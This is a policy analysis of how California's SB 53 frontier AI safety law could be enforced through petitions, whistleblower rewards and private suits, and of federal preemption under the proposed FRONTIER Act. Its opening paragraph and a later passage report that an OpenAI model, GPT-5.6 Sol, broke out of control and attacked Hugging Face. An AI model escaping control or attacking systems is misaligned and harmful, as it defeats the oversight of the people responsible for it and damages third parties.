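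Models also change faster than courts work. OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex in early February 2026. By July it was testing GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that broke out and attacked Hugging Face, according to Tom's Hardware's *California subpoenas OpenAI over rogue AI agents conducting hacking attacks*. If OpenAI used every version number in between, it moved to a new one about every seven weeks. Under a petition system with a 90-day deadline, the answer could arrive after the company had replaced the model.

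Finally, the companies largely write their own duties, because SB 53 mainly holds a developer to its own framework. The FRONTIER Act would change this somewhat by having a new Commerce Department official set minimum requirements for frameworks. Until a law does that, many disputes will start with what a company's published text means. Outsiders can argue about that as well as an attorney general can, so private participation suits this field better than its technical difficulty suggests.

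### One complaint, six procedures

The Midas Project could not use any of the six procedures under SB 53 in February 2026, so the description of how each would have worked is inferred from its rules elsewhere. The dates in the table assume that someone filed on February 10, the day *Fortune* reported the allegation, and that California had copied the deadlines of the closest existing model.

| Procedure | Who would file | What public documents could prove | When an answer would be due | Possible remedy |
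|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave to sue | The Midas Project, with a sworn statement | That the framework's meaning is debatable | No deadline; both sides' papers complete by March 12 | Penalty of up to $1 million, for the state |
| Qui tam suit | An OpenAI employee | Too little, because a relator generally needs unpublished evidence | April 11, unless a judge extends the 60 days | The same penalty, with up to 30 percent for the relator |
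| Petition with reasons | The Midas Project, or anyone else | Enough to raise the question; a petitioner need not prove a breach | May 11, after 90 days | A reasoned decision, and perhaps a state lawsuit |
| Petition with court backstop | The same petitioner | What the framework requires, but not how autonomous the model is | May 11, then 60 days to go to court | A ruling that the refusal was wrong, and a new decision |
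| Whistleblower reward | Someone who saw the test results | Nothing; a tip is useful because the facts are not public | April 11, for a first view on whether the tip is credible | Whatever the state wins, with an award for the tipster |
| Suit for a court order only | The Midas Project, if the law gave it standing | What the framework requires, and possibly that safeguards were missing | February 24, when two weeks' notice to OpenAI ends; then the judge decides | An order to add the safeguards |

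How much a plaintiff could prove from public documents depends on whose reading of the framework is correct. OpenAI had announced the model's high cyber rating, and it came close to admitting that it had not used the extra safeguards when it argued that it did not need them. If that rating alone triggers the safeguards, as the Midas Project argued, a plaintiff could almost prove the breach without internal documents. If OpenAI's reading is correct, the case depends on test results that only the company has seen in full.

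OpenAI would probably do best under the procedures that let an official decide what the framework means with little work. It could answer an application for leave to sue, or a petition, with a few pages on why its reading was reasonable. A hurried attorney general who agreed would give the company a written endorsement to show the next critic. That endorsement would be less secure if a court could review it, but OpenAI could offer the state a small settlement before the judge ruled.

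If a relator sued, the company could urge the attorney general to dismiss the suit because it would expose security details. If someone sued for a court order, the company could switch on the safeguards and argue that the judge had nothing left to order. It might also rewrite the disputed passage, though the law should not let that excuse the earlier breach. Rewards are harder to counter, but the company could show test results to fewer people, which would make a tip less likely and leave fewer people to notice a mistake.

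A competitor of OpenAI could pay a nonprofit to use any of the procedures open to outsiders. The competitor would gain least from a request for leave to sue, because the attorney general could refuse without OpenAI having to disclose anything. A petition would cost little and might produce a headline about an investigation just before a release. The competitor would gain most from a suit for a court order, which could expose internal documents and perhaps delay the model.

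Rewards give developers a less obvious way to trigger investigations of their rivals. Safety researchers move between developers, and a rival could encourage a new recruit to report a former employer. The recruit would collect any reward, and the rival would get an investigation of a competitor without paying for it. Such a tip might still be true, so an attorney general should not reject it because of where its author now works, but the office should know who the current employer is.

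### Scoring the six procedures

The scores in the next table run from 1 (poor) to 5 (good). They are judgments about how each design would work under a law like SB 53, based on the design's record elsewhere and on how the GPT-5.3-Codex complaint would probably have gone.

| Procedure | Detection | Willingness to act | Expertise | Cost | Resistance to abuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave to sue | 1: applicants must swear to facts they can rarely see | 1: the attorney general can refuse or never answer | 3: state lawyers check the theory but see no company records | 4: a decision on written papers | 5: the office can turn away a rival before suit |
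| Qui tam suit | 3: insiders can file, but the penalty is small | 3: a suit can go on without the state unless the state dismisses it | 3: the relator has documents but may lack the state's records | 2: officials must read every filing, and trials are long | 2: public frameworks invite automated claims |
| Petition with reasons | 2: anyone can file, mostly from public documents | 2: the office must explain itself but can say no | 3: depends on whether the office has specialists | 4: staff time but no trial | 4: no money and no delay, though rivals can seek publicity |
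| Petition with court backstop | 2: the same petitioners with the same documents | 3: a judge can reverse a refusal, often years later | 2: a generalist judge may have old evidence | 2: a full trial could occupy several lawyers | 3: a court case adds pressure and access to documents |
| Whistleblower reward | 4: reaches people who saw the tests, if the award is large enough | 1: the office can ignore a tip | 4: insiders can explain which records to demand | 4: the state mainly pays to sort tips | 4: tipsters cannot sell a settlement, but can send junk |
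| Suit for a court order only | 1: plaintiffs start with what is public | 4: no official can block it, but someone must pay for it | 2: the plaintiff must win access to evidence | 1: the company pays to defend weak suits and may lose sales | 2: fees, delay and secrets remain worth pursuing |

Row totals would be misleading, because a procedure that nobody uses would still score well on cost and resistance to abuse. For a hidden breach, detection and willingness to act matter most, and no procedure scores well on both. Rewards bring in evidence, but the attorney general can still choose not to act on it. A private suit for a court order can go ahead without the attorney general, but the plaintiff may not know enough to win. This is a reason to combine rewards with private suits.

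Rewards score 4 on detection, assuming a fund pays fixed awards. If California instead paid a percentage of SB 53's penalty, rewards would score 2 or 3 because the awards would be too small.

### Rewards plus a petition with a deadline

The simpler combination would amend SB 53 to add rewards and a duty to answer, while leaving every lawsuit to the attorney general.

1. Anyone who lives or works in California, and any nonprofit, may petition the attorney general over a breach of SB 53. Anyone with unpublished evidence, including a contractor or former employee, may send a tip through a lawyer without giving a name and later claim a reward.
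2. The attorney general must answer a petition within 45 days, stating whether the company appears to have broken the law and what the office will do. The office may extend the deadline once, by 60 days, if it needs more facts. It must tell tipsters within 60 days whether it will investigate.
3. The office keeps tips secret. It publishes petitions with its answers, leaves out security details, and gives a legislative committee the full version. An answer may not reveal that a tip exists.
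4. Filing is free, and neither side recovers legal fees. A yearly charge on large developers pays for the staff and for rewards of up to $2 million for serious breaches.
5. Petitioners and tipsters must disclose any payment or job from a competing developer. Competitors, and groups they pay to file, may send information but have no right to an answer or a reward. A tipster who now works for a competitor may claim a reward only for what they learned before taking that job. A petition never delays a release.

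The deadline is 45 days because OpenAI moved to a new version number about every seven weeks in the first half of 2026. The federal FRONTIER Act would also charge large developers for the system that registers them.

Under these terms, the Midas Project would have received an answer by March 27, or by May 26 if the office had taken the extension. The answer would have covered at least what the framework means, which the office could determine without an investigation. An engineer who had seen the proxy tests would have had a reason to contact the attorney general during those weeks, and the office could have used the tip to decide what to subpoena.

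The workload looks manageable. Some nuclear regulators said a single petition took 150 hours. At that rate, thirty petitions a year would take 4,500 hours, or about two and a half full-time jobs. Sorting tips would take more time, especially if software made junk tips easy to write.

Defenders of the attorney-general monopoly could object most strongly to the deadline. It would let petitioners decide which cases the office studied first, and would force the office to take a public position before it had the facts. Goldberg and Hansen argue that state investigators normally find out whether the developer, the business using the model or the customer was at fault before they choose a response. They say deciding whether to fine anyone, and how much, "requires prosecutorial judgment".

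OpenAI's conduct gives that objection some support. Forty-seven days after Bonta's subpoena, his office was still complaining that the company had not answered its questions. A 45-day deadline would often be too short to settle disputed facts, and even 105 days could be too short if a company resisted. The objection is much weaker when the dispute is about the wording of a published framework. The law could therefore let the office answer the wording question first and leave the factual one open, as long as it stated that the factual question was still open.

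Supporters of open citizen suits would reply that nothing forces the attorney general to meet a deadline that carries no penalty. The attorney general could miss it or send everyone the same one-paragraph refusal, and an engineer who had risked a career to report the breach could do nothing. The record of nuclear petitions suggests that this worry is justified. This combination would help most when the attorney general wanted to enforce the law but lacked information. If the attorney general did not want to enforce it, the combination would only reveal that unwillingness to the public.

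### Adding a suit when the enforcer stays silent

The more ambitious combination keeps those terms and lets a few organizations sue if the attorney general misses the deadline. It would need these additional terms.

1. Only listed organizations may sue. To join the list, an organization must be a nonprofit, have worked on AI safety or consumer protection for at least two years, and publish its sources of funding. A panel of retired judges keeps the list, because an attorney general could otherwise leave it empty.
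2. The right to sue arises only if the office has given no answer by the original or extended deadline. The organization must give the company and the attorney general 14 days' notice. The attorney general can prevent the suit by filing one over the same breach in that time, and must then pursue it diligently.
3. A judge may order the company to do what its framework promised at the time of the breach or to publish a missing document, but may not suspend a model's release or award money to the plaintiff. The state collects a large daily penalty if the company disobeys.
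4. The judge examines security details in private. The organization's lawyers may see them if the judge agrees, but its staff and donors may not.
5. A winning plaintiff recovers reasonable legal fees up to a cap. A plaintiff who brings a frivolous suit pays the company's fees. A judge must approve any settlement, which may include no other payment to the organization or its lawyers.
6. An organization may not take money from a frontier developer, or from a developer's owner or major investor, for two years before it files. Concealing such money ends the suit and makes the organization pay the company's costs.

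If a company violates an emergency order issued under the proposed FRONTIER Act, a judge must order it to comply, and the government does not have to prove irreparable harm. A state could apply the same rule to a proven breach of a safety framework.

How much the additional suit achieves depends on why the attorney general has not acted. Suppose again that 100 complaints arrive, 20 of them strong, and that the office pursues nine in ten of the strong complaints it reads and one in ten of the weak ones. If it has time to read only half, it pursues 9 strong complaints and 4 weak ones and leaves 50 unanswered. If the listed organizations choose from those 50 as carefully as the office would, they take up another 9 strong complaints and 4 weak ones. Together they pursue 18 strong complaints, as many as the office would have pursued if it had read everything.

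If the attorney general ignored all 100 cases, the organizations would be left to bring 18 strong suits and 8 weak ones. If the attorney general refused all 100 in writing, no private suits could go ahead. These numbers are based on the assumption that a nonprofit judges cases as well as the state does, but without subpoenas it would probably judge them worse.

If each suit cost $2 million to defend, as in the earlier settlement example, four weak suits a year would cost the developers $8 million. That is a significant sum, but much of the usual reason to bring a weak suit would be gone. Goldberg and Hansen describe a disability-access "tester" who filed more than 600 suits in five years against hotels where she did not intend to stay. Under the draft terms she could not have sued, and a listed organization that did the same would risk removal from the list.

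The most serious objection from defenders of the monopoly is that an attorney general may stay silent on purpose, to avoid alerting the company or because the state is preparing a larger case. The draft terms would force the office to reveal something within 105 days or risk letting a nonprofit sue first. If the nonprofit lost, a court might have settled the meaning of a framework against the state before the state had argued its case.

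The law could reduce that risk by letting the attorney general privately ask a judge for more time. It could also let the state bring its own case after a nonprofit loses, though the company would then have to defend the same conduct twice. Even with both measures, an attorney general with a real investigation under way would lose some control over its timing.

Supporters of open suits have an equally serious objection: the attorney general can block everyone's suits with a written refusal. The Federal Election Commission was able to prevent court review by briefly mentioning its discretion. The draft requires the attorney general to say whether the company broke the law, but an official who dislikes the law can adopt the company's reading of its own framework.

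Elections can also change an office's attitude quickly. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame et al., 2026) reports that Democrats won the attorney general's office in Georgia, Iowa, Kansas, Ohio and Texas in November. Supporters of open suits could reasonably object that enforcement of a safety duty should not depend on such results. The list would also shut out a new group that discovered a real breach, although the group could still petition and pass its evidence to a listed organization.

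Letting the organizations challenge refusals as well would answer the main objection, but would bring back the drawbacks of a court backstop. As a compromise, judges could review only refusals that rested on the wording of a framework, using the documents the office already had. That would cover the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute, but not cases where an attorney general wrongly accepted a company's account of its own tests.

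### Would federal law displace state enforcement?

Any of these designs would do little if Congress blocked the state laws they enforce. Section 9 of the FRONTIER Act would bar states from adopting or enforcing laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning catastrophic-risk disclosure, outside audits or incident reports. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) lists SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as examples of laws the clause targets. Section 9 has no end date. An earlier draft would have displaced state laws for only three years, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

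The clause's three areas do not expressly include a duty for developers to follow their own frameworks, so California could argue that this part of SB 53 survives. A developer would reply that the sponsors' summary shows Congress meant to displace the statute. The bill also leaves in place general laws that do not target AI developers. California's suit against OpenAI relies mainly on such laws, so it could probably continue.

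Under the bill, the U.S. attorney general could sue for penalties and an injunction, as could any state attorney general who had opted in to receive developers' incident reports. The bill gives members of the public no right to sue. They could report an incident to the Commerce Department but, as under SB 53, nobody would have to review the report. A developer could sue the government to challenge an emergency order against one of its models.

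In some ways the bill would be stronger than SB 53. The penalty is up to $1 million per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation. A safeguard missing for 150 days could therefore cost a developer $150 million, whereas under SB 53 the total would depend on how a court counts violations. The bill would also make any loss of control over a frontier model a reportable incident, while SB 53 requires death or bodily injury. The July intrusion into Hugging Face would almost certainly have been reportable under the bill.

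But the federal government would have priority over the states. A state attorney general would normally have to send the federal government a copy of the complaint before filing it. If the U.S. attorney general then sued over the same violations, the state's case would stop, and would resume only if the federal case ended without a binding decision on the merits. Unlike the Clean Air Act, which lets the government block a citizen's suit only if it pursues its own case diligently, the U.S. House bill has no diligence requirement. An administration friendly to a developer could file a narrow case, settle it cheaply and end the state's claim, although nothing suggests that the sponsors intend this.

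Rewards and petitions would be easier to reconcile with the bill than private suits. A duty to answer petitions binds the attorney general and a reward costs the state money, so neither seems to impose an obligation on developers, apart from the yearly charge that would pay for them. California could require its attorney general to opt in, answer petitions about breaches of the federal law and pay for tips that help prove those breaches.

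A suit by a listed organization would be more likely to fail, because it would enforce state duties that the bill displaces. Private plaintiffs might try to enforce the federal duties through California's Unfair Competition Law, as bank customers did with other federal duties in *Rose v. Bank of America*. Developers would argue that Congress had already chosen who could enforce the bill's duties. If the bill became law, courts would have to decide whether such suits were allowed.

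The bill will not become law in its present form soon. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records that the House sent it to two committees on July 23. If it has not passed when the current Congress ends in January 2027, it will expire, and Democrats will then control both chambers. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that Trahan is rewriting the bill to displace only less strict state laws, and that Obernolte has not yet agreed.

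Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) calls this approach "floor preemption" and notes that Trahan had released a summary but no full text as of late November. The new bill might not specify whether a state law counts as stricter if it imposes the same safety duties as the federal law but also allows private suits. Democrats will have 56 seats in the Senate, fewer than the 60 votes usually needed to end debate, and President Trump could veto any bill that passed.

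Industry groups want a single national standard. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that at a December panel, Matt Schruers of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, said the real question was whether the country had "a harmonized national approach". His examples were online-safety rules, but the argument applies to petitions too. If California, New York and Illinois each had to answer a petition about the same framework, they might interpret it in three different ways. Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a privacy group, replied that Congress should match the strongest state protections.

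Executive action has pressured states but has not displaced their AI laws. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to create a task force to challenge state AI laws. The same order cut off some federal broadband money for states whose AI laws the administration considers "onerous". Butler argues that a president has no authority to eliminate state laws. In July the Federal Trade Commission sought comment on a proposed statement that federal law overrides conflicting state AI laws such as Colorado's. Colorado replaced its law before any court had ruled on the challenges from xAI and the Justice Department.

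In the autumn the department merged that task force into a new Super Intelligence Task Force, which took over its staff and open matters, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOJ Stands Up Task Force to Counter AI Misuse*. The new body coordinates the department's civil suits over AI and advises on legislation that promotes innovation "without burdensome regulation", according to the National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force*. If the FRONTIER Act passed, the same department would decide when to sue frontier developers and when to halt a state's case.

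None of these executive measures gives anyone a new right to sue a developer. Neither does the September accord between Trump and the heads of the largest AI companies, which sets voluntary safety standards, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*.

The White House can also stop a state law before it passes. A Utah bill would have required frontier developers to publish safety plans and given whistleblowers a right to sue. In February 2026 the administration told the state senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The bill had cleared a house committee without dissent but died in the senate. Its sponsor, Doug Fiefia, has since won a senate seat and plans to reintroduce it.
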